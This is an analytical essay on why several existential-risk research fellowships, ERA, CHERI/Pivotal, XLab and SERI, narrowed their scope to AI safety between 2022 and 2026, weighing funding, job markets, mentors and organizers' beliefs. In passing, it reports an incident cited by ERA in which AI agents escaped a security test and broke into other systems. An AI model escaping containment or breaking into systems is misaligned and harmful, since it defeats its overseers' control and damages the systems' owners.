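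ERA had considered this problem a year earlier. Its organizers wondered whether to favor applicants without other good options, since the fellowship would change more for them. They decided not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, because the question would give them a reason to understate their alternatives. This was sensible for admissions, but ERA could have followed up afterwards. In 2023 it interviewed 80 people across all the areas and took 31. If it had also tracked the other 49, it could have made the kind of comparison Thomas-Walters proposes, separately for each risk.

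The jobs argument also applied better to some of the dropped risks than to others. ERA named nuclear policy and climate change as examples of fields where juniors struggle to make a difference. It didn't mention biosecurity, which had attracted almost as many applications as climate change and which ERA later brought back. It also didn't mention cross-risk work. The shortage of junior jobs was a plausible reason to close two small streams, but to justify an AI-only program, ERA also needed to argue that AI deserved the remaining places.

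ERA cited a "timely opportunity" to influence how AI developed, which came close to arguing that AI was the most urgent risk, but it also insisted that the other risks were no less important than before. Von Knebel sympathized with the wish to act while there was still time, and had changed his own focus over the previous year. But he found it odd that an organization once called the Existential Risk Alliance would turn to a single risk, and he asked whether a new theory of change would follow.

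By 2026, ERA was making a more direct case for focusing on AI. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, Reuben (2026) wrote for ERA that the next two to three years could be critical and that only a handful of mentors and organizations were working on the problem. She cited an incident that July in which AI agents from OpenAI had escaped from a security test and broken into other systems. Anyone who shares this view has a good reason to run an AI fellowship, regardless of where the mentors live or what the 2023 alumni went on to do. But this is a judgment about priorities, whereas ERA had presented the switch in 2024 mainly as a judgment about its own strengths.

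### Did fellows learn more in a mixed cohort?

Futerman's strongest objection was that fellows benefited from being around people who worked on other risks. Many had told ERA so, and he had found it useful as a fellow himself. The best evidence is ERA's survey of the 2023 cohort at the end of the summer. Fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10, but their gain in research skills at only 7.1. Many credited the reading groups and the introductory workshop for what they had learned.

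The workshop took up the first two days. Staff from ERA and CSER spoke about the history, ethics and methods of research on existential risk, and openly disagreed with one another. Fellows new to the subject seemed to get the most out of the workshop, while a few who already knew the field found it less useful. Almost every later event drew people from several areas, and some fellows set up a discussion group on climate change together with the miscellaneous stream.

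Research skills were harder to teach. Many fellows lacked training in the methods their projects needed, and the shared program did little for narrowly defined projects. ERA tried to add training in methods but judged the attempt rather unsuccessful. It blamed the range of subjects, since someone doing mathematical work on AI agents and someone studying treaties on extreme risks need completely different skills. Small streams made this worse, because five climate fellows with one research manager are too small a group for much of a class.

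These scores suggest that specialized training is better, but they are weak evidence because they are self-reports from one summer, with no single-risk cohort for comparison. Many in the 2023 cohort called contact with other fellows the most important part of the program, but this doesn't prove that a mixed group is better, since MATS alumni, who had all worked on AI, also valued their peers highly.

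Choosing AI probably did not solve the problem of methods either. In 2024 one fellow studied the mathematics of how neural networks learn, another the law of punitive damages, and a third whether AI chips could have a self-destruct mechanism. These three had little more in common than a climate modeler and an arms control researcher. A treaty researcher who works on AI has more to learn from one who works on nuclear weapons than from most technical AI fellows. ERA seems to recognize this when it hires, since one of its current AI governance managers is a nuclear nonproliferation specialist who used to work for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2023 results were as good a reason to group fellows by method as to drop four of the five subjects.

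Specialization brought practical advantages. ERA's AI fellowship now has seven research managers, with at least two for each track, so a fellow has a better chance of finding one who knows the topic. In 2023 most areas had one manager. Selection also became simpler. In 2023 ERA found that it could not compare application scores between areas, because each had its own questions, so it had to use judgment to decide how many places each risk should get. An AI-only program still has to divide places among its tracks, but it no longer has to weigh a climate project against one on engineered viruses.

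In 2024 the fellowship dropped work on existential risk in general, and its new rules allowed work across several risks only if one of them was AI. A study of machine learning in nuclear command systems, like the one Peter Rautenbach did in 2022, could still have qualified as AI governance. But in 2023 one fellow had asked what the study of existential risk could learn from research on ordinary disasters, which pays more attention to who is vulnerable and less to the hazard itself, and that project would not have qualified.

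The fellows have also changed in a way that makes the old mix of risks less useful to them. More than 60% of the 2022 cohort were undergraduates. Judging by their biographies, so were about a third of the fellows in 2024 and no more than five of the 24 listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. The 2026 group included a former criminal prosecutor, a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone who had spent ten years at Google. A two-day introduction to the full range of existential risks is most useful to students who have not yet chosen a field, and ERA now takes few of them.

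## Did the programs in Switzerland, Chicago and elsewhere change in the same way?

Of the other mixed programs, only Switzerland's CHERI changed in much the same way as Cambridge's ERA. CHERI limited its fellowship to AI and biosecurity in early 2024, within weeks of ERA's switch to AI, and kept biosecurity as a separate subject for about another year. Chicago's XLab still had places for nuclear researchers in 2026, and Stanford's SERI kept its fellowship open to all four risks.

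### From CHERI to Pivotal Research

CHERI started small, with a six-week summer program on global catastrophic risks for Swiss students. Naomi Nederlof, later its director, received $34,064 for the program, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a list of grants from an effective altruist funder. Two later Open Philanthropy grants, totaling $286,500, supported a fellowship on the same broad subject. In 2023 CHERI still invited research on global catastrophic risks in general.

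CHERI's scope narrowed the following winter. In a job advertisement that closed on 23 February 2024, it sought research managers for its "main research areas" of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, AI governance and policy, and technical AI safety, but none for nuclear or climate projects. ERA had not yet announced its own change. CHERI changed its name and moved to London later, although the organizers may well have planned both changes together with the narrower scope.

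That spring CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. Pivotal Research (2024) said it changed its name because its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. It now wanted fellows to focus on "emerging technologies," a phrase that covers AI and biotechnology but hardly nuclear weapons or climate change. The phrase describes which risks Pivotal kept but doesn't explain why a risk had to be new.

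A commenter asked why the fellowship was leaving Switzerland, since London already had many similar programs. Pivotal replied that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. It had also learned that a fellowship cannot build a new hub by itself, because it runs for only part of the year and most people then leave. Access to mentors mattered little, since Pivotal expected most meetings to be online. London offered fellows other people to work alongside, and many of those at LISA worked on AI. Apollo Research and the MATS extension program both had desks there.

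Tobias Häberli, who had been CHERI's program director, now directed Pivotal with Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research at ERA in Cambridge.

Biosecurity was one of three areas in the 2024 call, but Pivotal Research (2024) reported in its call for the next round that only two of the 15 fellows had been in biosecurity, compared with seven in AI governance and six in technical AI safety. A program may therefore accept a much narrower range of fellows than its call for applications allows.

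Biosecurity was still on the list for the cohort that began in February 2025. The following month, *Applications Open* (Häberli and Räuker, 2025) replaced it with "AI-Bio" for the summer. Pivotal also changed how it matched fellows with mentors. Previously, applicants proposed a project, and a research manager helped those who were accepted to adapt it and find a mentor. Under the new "mentor-first" system, Pivotal listed researchers and their lines of work, and people applied to one or more of the researchers.

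As at MATS, this gave mentors more influence over what fellows studied. A student with an idea about hospital ventilation could once have submitted it and hoped that Pivotal would find a supervisor. Under the new system, the student needed a mentor who already wanted to work on something similar. Pivotal also offered to match applicants with mentors itself, but recommended that anyone who wanted this also apply to ERA.

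Few of the mentors worked on biology. The call for early 2026, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Räuker 2025), listed 20 projects, with more to come. Only one concerned biology, and it involved building tests of AI models' biological risks. Another mentor was Oscar Delaney, apparently the same person who had worked on screening DNA orders as a CERI fellow in 2022. He now offered a project on geopolitical power and artificial superintelligence. A notice from Harvard career services described the whole program as research on the safety and governance of "frontier AI systems."

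By April 2026, Pivotal was recruiting people who wanted to help AI go well. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Räuker and colleagues (2026) reported 129 alumni from seven cohorts and an acceptance rate of around 3%, and planned for a cohort of about 25. The fellowship still covered biology through its AIxBio track, but a project on masks or outbreak detection had no obvious place until Pivotal started a separate biodefense fellowship that August.

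### XLab widened its scope before narrowing it

The Chicago program moved toward AI less directly. As the Chicago School of Existential Risk, most likely in 2022, it offered places only in AI and biosecurity. After it became XLab, it added extreme climate change and nuclear safety, according to XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023). It expected to take 10 to 20 fellows, at least half of them in AI, which left at most 5 to 10 places for the other three risks together. ERA probably had a similar balance that summer, but XLab set its minimum for AI in advance.

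Climate change was the first subject to lose its separate category. In 2024 UChicago XLab asked for research on AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers", which make other disasters more likely or more damaging. Its examples of risk multipliers included migration caused by climate change, vulnerable infrastructure and wars between states. Someone studying climate migration could still apply under this heading, but research on whether extreme warming could directly bring down civilization fit less naturally. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025) lists the same subjects a year later.

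In 2026 XLab listed only AI safety and security, nuclear security, and the overlap of the two as its topics. It argued that AI safety is so young a field that a dedicated newcomer can reach its frontier within months, and that hardly anyone understands both AI and nuclear weapons. It also argued for nuclear research unrelated to AI, on the grounds that nuclear specialists have neglected what would happen after a detonation, including nuclear winter and civil defense, and rely on outdated Cold War assumptions about deterrence. A study of nuclear winter was therefore eligible at XLab but not at ERA.

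XLab did not explain in the call why it had left out pathogens. A shortage of mentors is an unlikely reason, because XLab fellows propose their own question and then, with help from the staff, approach experts who might advise them. XLab's organizers set the limits on subjects themselves, whereas the range at Pivotal depends heavily on who agrees to be a mentor.

XLab also began to look for more experienced applicants. In 2023 it welcomed students with any amount of research experience and presented the summer as a chance to explore existential risk as a new subject. In 2026 it wanted people who already knew their field and had shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security. It expected those with technical projects to have finished ARENA, an AI safety training course, or something similar. The stipend for fellows living in university housing rose from $7,000 to $10,000.

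ERA's fellows had also become more experienced, but this did not happen at every program. Pivotal still accepts anyone over 18, and its past fellows include first-year undergraduates.

XLab's founder, the physicist Daniel Holz, continued to argue for studying risks together. He told the magazine *Physics Today* that the danger from AI is generally "AI plus something else," such as nuclear command and control, infrastructure or cyberattacks. He also said that students are not satisfied when told to pick one threat and work only on that (Feder, 2026, *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*). His first point is a good argument for studying the overlap of AI and nuclear security. The second is hard to reconcile with a call that had just closed the fellowship to most biosecurity and climate projects. One past topic in the article, monitoring wastewater for signs of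 a pandemic, would probably not have qualified in 2026.

Although XLab has narrowed the fellowship, its main training program, it has kept its broader ambitions as an institution. More than 100 students have taken part in the fellowship since 2022, but XLab also teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and supports student research throughout the year. In 2023 it was working towards a minor in existential risk studies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023). Holz now hopes to create a new discipline that covers all the existential threats.

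### What became of CERI and LERI?

According to *Announcing ERA* (Shiralkar, 2022), CERI was supposed to become a student group with local projects after the Cambridge fellowship left it in December 2022. It did, and it continued to cover existential risk in general. In November 2023 it held SprintX, a weekend hackathon with £500 in prizes, where teams had less than 24 hours to make something that would help people understand the risks to civilization, according to All Hackathons. The next month it received a grant for student group expenses. *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, now lists the grant as $50,006.

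In March 2025, a year after ERA's switch, CERI was still active and hosted a careers talk with CSER on preventing human extinction and the collapse of civilization, as part of the university's public Cambridge Festival. Cambridge students could therefore still learn about the whole range of risks through CERI, but the fellowship that had once been the next step now took only AI projects.

There is almost no public record of LERI, the London initiative. Shiralkar named it in 2022 but gave no details, and there is no known call for a LERI fellowship. This is too little evidence to count LERI as a mixed program that turned to AI, or even as one that closed.

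### The calls compared

The table shows which risks each fellowship accepted as topics. "Bio" stands for biosecurity, and a dash marks a year with no known list of risks. It excludes the separate biology fellowships that ERA and Pivotal started in 2026.

| Program | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI, then Pivotal | Global catastrophic risks in general | – | Global catastrophic risks in general | AI, bio | AI, bio; from summer AI, AIxBio | AI, AIxBio |
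| XLab | Not yet running | AI, bio | AI, bio, nuclear, climate | AI, bio, nuclear, risk multipliers | AI, bio, nuclear, risk multipliers | AI, nuclear |
| CERI, then ERA | – | AI, bio, nuclear, climate, other | AI, bio, nuclear, climate, other | AI | AI | AI |
| SERI | AI, bio, nuclear, climate | – | – | – | Existential risks in general | AI, bio, nuclear, climate |

ERA and Pivotal both became AI safety programs. ERA dropped the other risks in one step, while Pivotal took about a year and kept a little biology. XLab narrowed only partly. Comparing just its first and latest calls would be misleading, because it replaced biosecurity with nuclear security and covered the widest range of risks in between. SERI's fellowship shows no lasting change, and neither does CERI's student group, at least up to 2025.

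MATS, which grew out of SERI, is the clearest example of branching. CHERI had a looser connection of this kind with Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a new fellowship it partnered with in summer 2022. According to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the program was looking for researchers in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and sociology to spend 10 to 12 weeks applying their own field to AI safety, with an alignment researcher as mentor. PIBBSS did not replace CHERI's own fellowship, which still covered risks other than AI a year later.

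Only two of the four programs switched to AI, but the two that kept other risks were difficult to get into from abroad. In 2023 and 2026, XLab, to which ERA had referred people interested in other risks, required applicants to have permission to work in the United States. In 2025 it was open only to students at American institutions. SERI now accepts only Stanford students. From 2024 on, a student in Europe who wanted to spend a summer working on nuclear war or climate collapse probably could not do so through any of the four fellowships.

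### Programs that began with AI alone

The overall mix of training also changed because new programs opened, and most of those in the same cities covered only AI. In Cambridge, students and professionals formed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which held events in the same Sidney Street building as CERI's hackathon. Open Philanthropy gave the hub about $210,000 for events, fellowships, retreats and salaries, roughly four times the grant to CERI's student group. CERI's grant covered only student expenses, while the hub could pay staff to organize its activities.

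LASR Labs, a research program set up in London, helps people move into full-time careers in AI safety and received about $289,000 from Open Philanthropy. Oxford students started a group for technical AI safety, and *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* describes its talks, courses and supervised research projects. Inside XLab, the undergraduate Jo Jiao also helped start an AI safety group, with speakers, research groups and its own fellowship. Jiao told *Physics Today* that the group aimed to interest students in AI safety and help them direct their careers towards it.

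These new programs probably raised AI's share of all places more than the conversions did. In summer 2026 MATS had 120 fellows, compared with 24 at ERA, about 25 at Pivotal and a planned 15 to 20 at XLab. Even if ERA and Pivotal had kept their old mix of subjects, most fellows across these programs would have worked on AI. New programs can lower the other risks' share without removing any existing places, so a falling share is poor evidence of how many places those risks lost.

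At least one new program covers several risks instead of focusing on AI. In 2025 CSER launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, according to Feder, and CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027. Cambridge therefore still trains people to work on several risks, but through degrees that take a year or more instead of a paid summer program.

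## What pushed so many programs towards AI?

The turn to AI has five plausible reasons. The programs' main funder prioritized AI, more students may have wanted to work on it after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI safety offered more junior jobs, it had more mentors, and organizers may have come to believe that very powerful AI was near. Organizers' beliefs and the growth in jobs probably mattered most. The funder's influence is hard to separate from either, because its staff shared the belief and its grants paid for many of the jobs. But there is no sign that the funder told any program to stop working on other risks.

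These explanations lead to different predictions. If the funder drove the change, programs should have narrowed after the funder changed its criteria, and should have received more money for doing so. If applicants drove it, the non-AI streams should have run short of good applicants. If jobs drove it, programs should have kept the risks with the most job openings. A shortage of mentors should have mattered most where fellows had to choose from a fixed list. If organizers' beliefs drove it, programs with the same funder and similar applicants should have made different choices depending on who ran them.

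### What the main funder paid for

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported all of the programs. These are its main grants to them.

| Date | Program | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 over two years | Student education about global catastrophic risks |
| Mar 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | Summer research on reducing existential risk |
| Jun 2022 | Chicago School of Existential Risk | $207,000 over 18 months | Student research on reducing existential risks |
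| 2022 | MATS, second cohort | $1,008,127 | Talks, workshops and mentorship in AI alignment |
| Jan 2023 | ERA | £661,720 | Student research on reducing existential risks |
| May 2023 | XLab | $285,000 | Student fellowship on reducing existential risks |
| May 2023 | CHERI | $286,500 | Student research on global catastrophic risks |
| Apr 2024 | ERA | £611,738 | The 2024 fellowship |
| 2024 | Pivotal | CHF 354,860 | Student research on global catastrophic risks |
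| Jun 2024 | XLab | $301,800 | Student fellowship on reducing existential risks |
| For 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 | Two AI fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance |
| May 2025 | XLab | $380,800 | Student research on "AI and other existential risk areas" |

Of these programs, only MATS got its money from Open Philanthropy's budget for risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists SERI's $1.5 million under catastrophic risks in general, for fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Most of the other money came from a budget for building the community of people who work on such risks, which the funder later called capacity building. According to Good Ventures, XLab's 2025 grants also came from that budget, but XLab got them through a request for work on transformative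 AI.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, had favored AI for years by then. In 2021 it asked for proposals for programs that would interest gifted people aged 15 to 25 in improving the long-term future, and gave SERI's summer program as an example. It hoped they would enter careers such as AI alignment research and work on risks from synthetic biology. The call for proposals did not mention nuclear war or climate change.

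In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* listed projects on which her team might spend tens of millions of dollars more. The list included recruiting for AI safety and mentioned no other single risk. That August, Open Philanthropy repeated most of the list and added a line inviting recruitment for other causes that affect the long-term future.

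In August 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced its 2021 request for proposals with two new ones. The first, Rose and Bergal's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, invited projects that help people start working on the risks of AI that could change civilization as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its listed fields included alignment research, AI governance, information security and the economics of AI. The second, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, covered biosecurity, forecasting, effective altruism and catastrophic risks in general.

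### How a call can change a program without asking it to

Suppose the organizers of a fellowship covering five subjects have to apply for money every year. They read that the funder wants more people in AI safety, and that its three examples of good training programs all teach AI safety. They put their AI alumni first in the application. When they choose the next cohort, they have a reason to admit more AI fellows, since those are the fellows they expect to report on, and their nuclear stream shrinks even though nobody has rejected it.

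If AI programs win more and larger grants, they will make up more of the programs that survive, even if no organizer changes their program. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten grants from March to June 2025, and six have AI or alignment in their titles. XLab's grant, for about $245,000, was the only one for a research fellowship that covered other risks as well as AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses mainly on AI safety, received $25.6 million.

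The funder's way of measuring success may also have favored AI. In 2023 it asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and 60% named at least one program or organization that its capacity-building team supported. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal describes the respondents as people doing, or likely to do, valuable work on catastrophic risks. The employers she mentions are AI companies and organizations working on AI. The survey was therefore probably less likely to include a former fellow working in nuclear policy, and the program that trained that fellow would get less credit. *The soul of EA is in trouble* makes the broader charge that career changes into AI had always, to some degree, been the main measure of success for such programs.

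The grant record alone cannot show that funding pushed programs towards AI. Organizers who had chosen AI for their own reasons would have answered the same request for proposals and received the same grant, and the record omits failed applications. Better evidence would be a mixed program that the funder turned down, or a renewal application in which organizers explained why they were cutting a stream.

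The relevant evidence mostly counts against direct pressure. CHERI and ERA had both narrowed by March 2024, five months before the AI request. Even afterwards, applicants had little reason to present a mixed program as an AI program, because Open Philanthropy told them their choice between the two requests was "unlikely to make a difference" to the outcome.

Switching to AI also brought ERA almost no immediate increase in funding per fellow. Its grant came to about £21,300 per fellow in 2023, when it covered every risk, and about £21,800 in 2024, when it covered only AI. The funder revised both figures in April 2025, so the original awards may have differed more. The next grant was three times as large, but it covered two fellowships and a conference, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. XLab's funding rose by a third between 2023 and 2025, even though XLab still accepted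 projects on pathogens and nuclear weapons.

The grants' stated purposes did not closely match the programs' scope either. Open Philanthropy described Pivotal's 2024 grant as support for research on global catastrophic risks, although by then Pivotal accepted only AI and biosecurity projects.

XLab is the best evidence of the funder's influence, because it narrowed its focus in the year after it received money through the AI request. But it dropped biosecurity and kept nuclear security, in which the funder had shown much less interest. The funder had named biosecurity as a priority in 2021, and one of its staff, Abbey, requested more training in the field in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* (2026). Organizers trying to please the funder would probably have kept biosecurity and dropped nuclear security.

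Open Philanthropy could still have influenced the programs less directly. In August 2022 it said that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited its outreach program. It had funded 25 of about 70 relevant applications in a year. Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a foundation that had been another large funder of such work. Open Philanthropy paused its grants for long-term causes and then set a new standard for them, according to Longterm Wiki. Organizers planning their 2024 programs therefore had fewer other funders to apply to if Open Philanthropy refused them, and may have become more careful to propose what it liked.

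Program staff would also have had reasons not to complain about pressure. One commenter on *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), a June 2023 memo on how to recruit people, offered mild criticism partly because people who want grants have an incentive not to disagree with funders in public. The lack of complaints from staff is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure they felt.

However, programs could have followed the advice in Zabel's memo without dropping the other risks, and a mixed fellowship on existential risks would have suited it well. She wanted recruiters to start with existential risk instead of effective altruism. She also favored some direct recruitment into AI or biosecurity, but thought a broader label was still useful for introducing newcomers to the background ideas.

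### Did applicants lose interest in the other risks?

ERA's 2023 figures, the only known count of applicants by risk area, show no shortage of applicants outside AI. The four other areas had roughly 20 applicants for each of their estimated 16 places.

ChatGPT did not bring a rush of applicants to the Cambridge fellowship, at least at first. The fellowship received 627 applications in 2023, compared with about 650 applicants in 2022. AI's share may have risen, but the 2022 total has no breakdown by subject. At Chicago, XLab added nuclear and climate projects in spring 2023, which suggests that students there were not interested only in AI.

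AI programs have since become very popular. One round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. But neither IAPS nor MATS offered a choice of risks, so their totals don't show which risk applicants would have picked. SERI and XLab applicants still had a choice in 2026, so the two programs could help answer this by publishing a breakdown of their 2026 applications by subject.

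High demand for AI places could also have drawn organizers towards AI, even though their other streams were full. An organizer may expect to find more outstanding people among 100 good AI applicants than among 30 good nuclear applicants. This would be a reason to move some places to AI, but it hardly explains closing every other stream.

### Were there more jobs in AI safety?

AI safety had a growing number of jobs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than 1,000 did in 2025. There seems to be no comparable count for biosecurity, nuclear risk or extreme climate change, and no count of junior openings in any of the four fields.

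The comparison between fields therefore depends on people who saw fellows look for work. Two former research managers criticized ERA's switch in comments on its announcement (ERA, 2024), but both agreed that AI had more openings. One of them, Moritz von Knebel, thought many more opportunities had appeared in AI over the previous year than in nuclear or climate work, though the number of people entering the field partly offset this. Both men knew the fellows well, but they had seen only a few dozen of them, and very few outside AI who were free to take a job.

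The funder's spending makes their impression believable. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. For biosecurity, it reported $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Biosecurity funding grew about as fast, but AI received more than five times as much in 2024 and 2025.

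A lot of this money pays salaries. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. It also recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Training programs can therefore follow the funder's priorities just by noticing where their alumni find work. So evidence that jobs drove the change is also partly evidence of the funder's influence, though that influence is much less direct than a condition on a grant.

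The jobs explanation only partly fits the programs' choices of which subjects to keep. Pivotal kept biosecurity and dropped nuclear and climate projects, which fits the explanation if biosecurity had more openings for junior people. But ERA dropped biosecurity along with its other non-AI subjects, and XLab later dropped biosecurity while keeping nuclear security.

By 2026, the job market was also a weaker reason to train more AI researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that train and support people in the field, estimated that programs would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows that year, according to 80,000 Hours. This may well be more people than the whole field employed in 2025. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers is lower, and the field is still growing quickly. But some jobs already draw hundreds of applicants, few of whom have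 the skills employers want.

Kairos and Constellation expected only about 300 fellows in non-research programs. 80,000 Hours thinks the worse shortage is of people to run programs and organizations. A research fellowship that chose AI because of its job market might now do more good by training organizers.

### Did programs run out of mentors for the other risks?

AI had plenty of potential mentors, and MATS turned away most of the people who applied to mentor. But the mixed programs, CERI in 2022 and ERA in 2023, had also found mentors for their other subjects.

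Mentors probably had more effect on programs that had already narrowed their focus. Pivotal's mentor-first system left little room for biology from 2025 on, but Pivotal had stopped taking nuclear and climate projects a year earlier, when fellows still proposed their own topics. XLab also narrowed its focus, even though its fellows approach experts themselves.

### Did the organizers believe that powerful AI was near?

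Some of the people involved had moved from other risks to AI before ChatGPT. Ryan Kidd of MATS began in climate activism, then modeled nuclear winter. According to the career summary that Bergal published, he turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. He had done so by the time he joined the MATS pilot in 2021.

In a July 2022 memo, Zabel wrote that many people who had entered the field through effective altruism were already mainly worried about "imminent x-risk and transformative technology." When she published the memo a year later, she added that the advance of AI now seemed a stronger reason for her argument than any other she had listed. Von Knebel wrote in 2024 that he had changed his own focus "somewhat radically" over the previous 12 months. His former employer had changed its scope in the same period, though he criticized its reasons.

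ERA closed streams that had enough applicants and mentors. The other explanations don't easily account for this, but a belief that AI is the most urgent risk would. Organizers who held that belief would have reason to give a stream's places to AI even if the stream had not failed.

The evidence for this is indirect, though. In 2024 neither ERA nor Pivotal gave a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive as its main reason for narrowing. ERA made that argument openly in 2026, after two years of running only AI programs, and people often find better reasons for a choice after making it. Funding may also shape beliefs, since an organizer who spends every day with AI researchers and depends on a funder worried about AI will hear the case for working on AI risk more often than the case for working on any other risk.

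People could also support narrowing without this belief. Gideon Futerman, who had managed ERA's climate stream, tentatively accepted the switch because of the jobs. Minutes of the decisions at ERA and CHERI, or interviews with the people who made them, would be much better evidence than public statements.

### Timing and the programs that stayed broad

ChatGPT came too late to explain the first AI programs. MATS started in late 2021, and the Chicago fellowship was already limited to AI and biosecurity in 2022. Open Philanthropy had named the same two subjects in its 2021 request, so its preferences may have shaped how the fellowship began. Even so, XLab added nuclear and climate projects a year after the fellowship's 2022 program.

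The release of ChatGPT fits the timing of the changes at Cambridge and in Switzerland better. Organizers had little time to rethink their summer 2023 programs after it came out, and both fellowships still covered catastrophic risks in general that summer. The summer 2024 programs were the first they could plan after watching a full year of rapid AI progress, and both fellowships narrowed to AI in the months before. This timing is consistent with ChatGPT changing the organizers' minds or expanding the job market. It is also consistent with growing applicant demand for AI work, but ERA had turned away hundreds of people who wanted to work on other risks.

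SERI shows that none of the outside pressures was enough by itself to turn a program towards AI. It had the same funder, which followed the $1.5 million with another $630,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative general support*. Its students could see the same job market, and many of the best AI mentors worked an hour away in Berkeley. Yet its fellowship was still open to all four risks in 2026.

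One difference between the programs is who ran them. Two professors who specialized in pandemics, climate change and nuclear war led SERI, and a physicist who wants to study the threats together founded XLab. ERA and Pivotal were independent nonprofits whose main work was the fellowship. This pattern supports the explanation that organizers' beliefs pushed programs towards AI, since people who have spent a career on nuclear war or infectious disease are unlikely to decide that their subject no longer belongs in the program.

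It also fits the funding explanation. A professor keeps their job if a grant for student fellowships ends, but the staff of a small nonprofit may not, so ERA and Pivotal had more reason to anticipate what the funder wanted. Four programs are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

SERI may also have felt less need to change because it had already created MATS, which gave Stanford students interested in AI another program to join. But a separate AI program was not enough to keep ERA's fellowship broad. Cambridge had an AI safety hub in the same office as ERA by 2024, and ERA still stopped covering other risks.

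## How many people did the mixed programs send into other risk fields?

The mixed programs probably sent very few people into other risk fields. Cambridge's fellowship, the best documented of them, had about 13 fellows a year in biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change before it switched to AI. A reasonable guess is that about two of them a year went on to work in those fields and would not have done so otherwise, but the figure could be anywhere from less than one to five or six. Several of the other fellows went into AI.

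### Fellows by risk and year

The program that began as CERI had supported a little over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. Of these, 24 took part in 2022 and 31 in 2023, so the first summer, 2021, had at least six.

| Summer | AI | Biosecurity | Nuclear | Climate | Miscellaneous | All fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – | probably 0 | – | at least 6 |
| 2022 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 (3 with no known stream) |
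| 2023 | 10–15 | about 5 | 3–5 | 5 | 4–5 | 31 |
| 2024 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The 2022 figures come from CERI's list of symposium talks. The climate column also relies on Gideon Futerman's count of seven climate fellows in all, five of them in 2023. The other two are on the 2022 list, so 2021 probably had none.

The rest of the 2023 row is an estimate. The upper figure for AI assumes that every stream accepted the same share of its applicants. If ERA instead kept its six areas equal, as it had planned, each got about five places, and only about ten fellows worked on AI. Climate change, the only area whose number is known, gets five places under either assumption, so that number doesn't show which is right. The switch to AI therefore closed between 16 and 21 places outside AI each summer, including the miscellaneous ones.

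SERI had 33 fellows in summer 2022 and CHERI had 21, bringing the total at the three largest programs to 78. A survey that summer counted fellows at all three by risk, but it covered only the 50 who answered its last questionnaire.

### Where did the Cambridge fellows go?

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows who now work on risks from frontier AI, and seven of them appear on the 2022 list of talks. Of those seven, three had been AI fellows and the other four had worked on something else.

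| Fellow | Project in 2022 | Listed in AI at |
|---|---|---|
| Hamza Chaudhry | Global health governance of catastrophic biological risks | Future of Life Institute |
| Oscar Delaney | Screening DNA orders | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Carson Ezell | Institutions for governing space | Harvard University |
| Moritz von Knebel | Future generations in political decisions | Institute for Law & AI |

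At least 4 of the 15 fellows outside the AI stream moved into AI. The number may be higher, because ERA describes the 27 alumni it lists as only some of those in the field. ERA has no comparable list of alumni working on other risks, so the fellows who stayed in biosecurity or nuclear policy are much harder to find.

In his comment on ERA's 2024 announcement, Futerman gives a higher figure, 75% of the 2022 fellows in one unnamed non-AI area. The nuclear stream is a candidate because it had four fellows, and 75% of four is three. The miscellaneous stream would fit at least as well if one of the fellows missing from the list of talks was in it, which would bring it to four too. Two of its three known fellows are among ERA's 27, and the third had studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems, while none of the nuclear fellows is among the 27.

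Any estimate of how many people the other fields lost depends on which stream Futerman meant. The miscellaneous stream did not correspond to a single profession, so no particular field lost recruits when its fellows moved into AI. If Futerman meant the nuclear stream, three of the four people it trained in 2022 had, within two years, either left nuclear risk for AI or begun dividing their work between the two.

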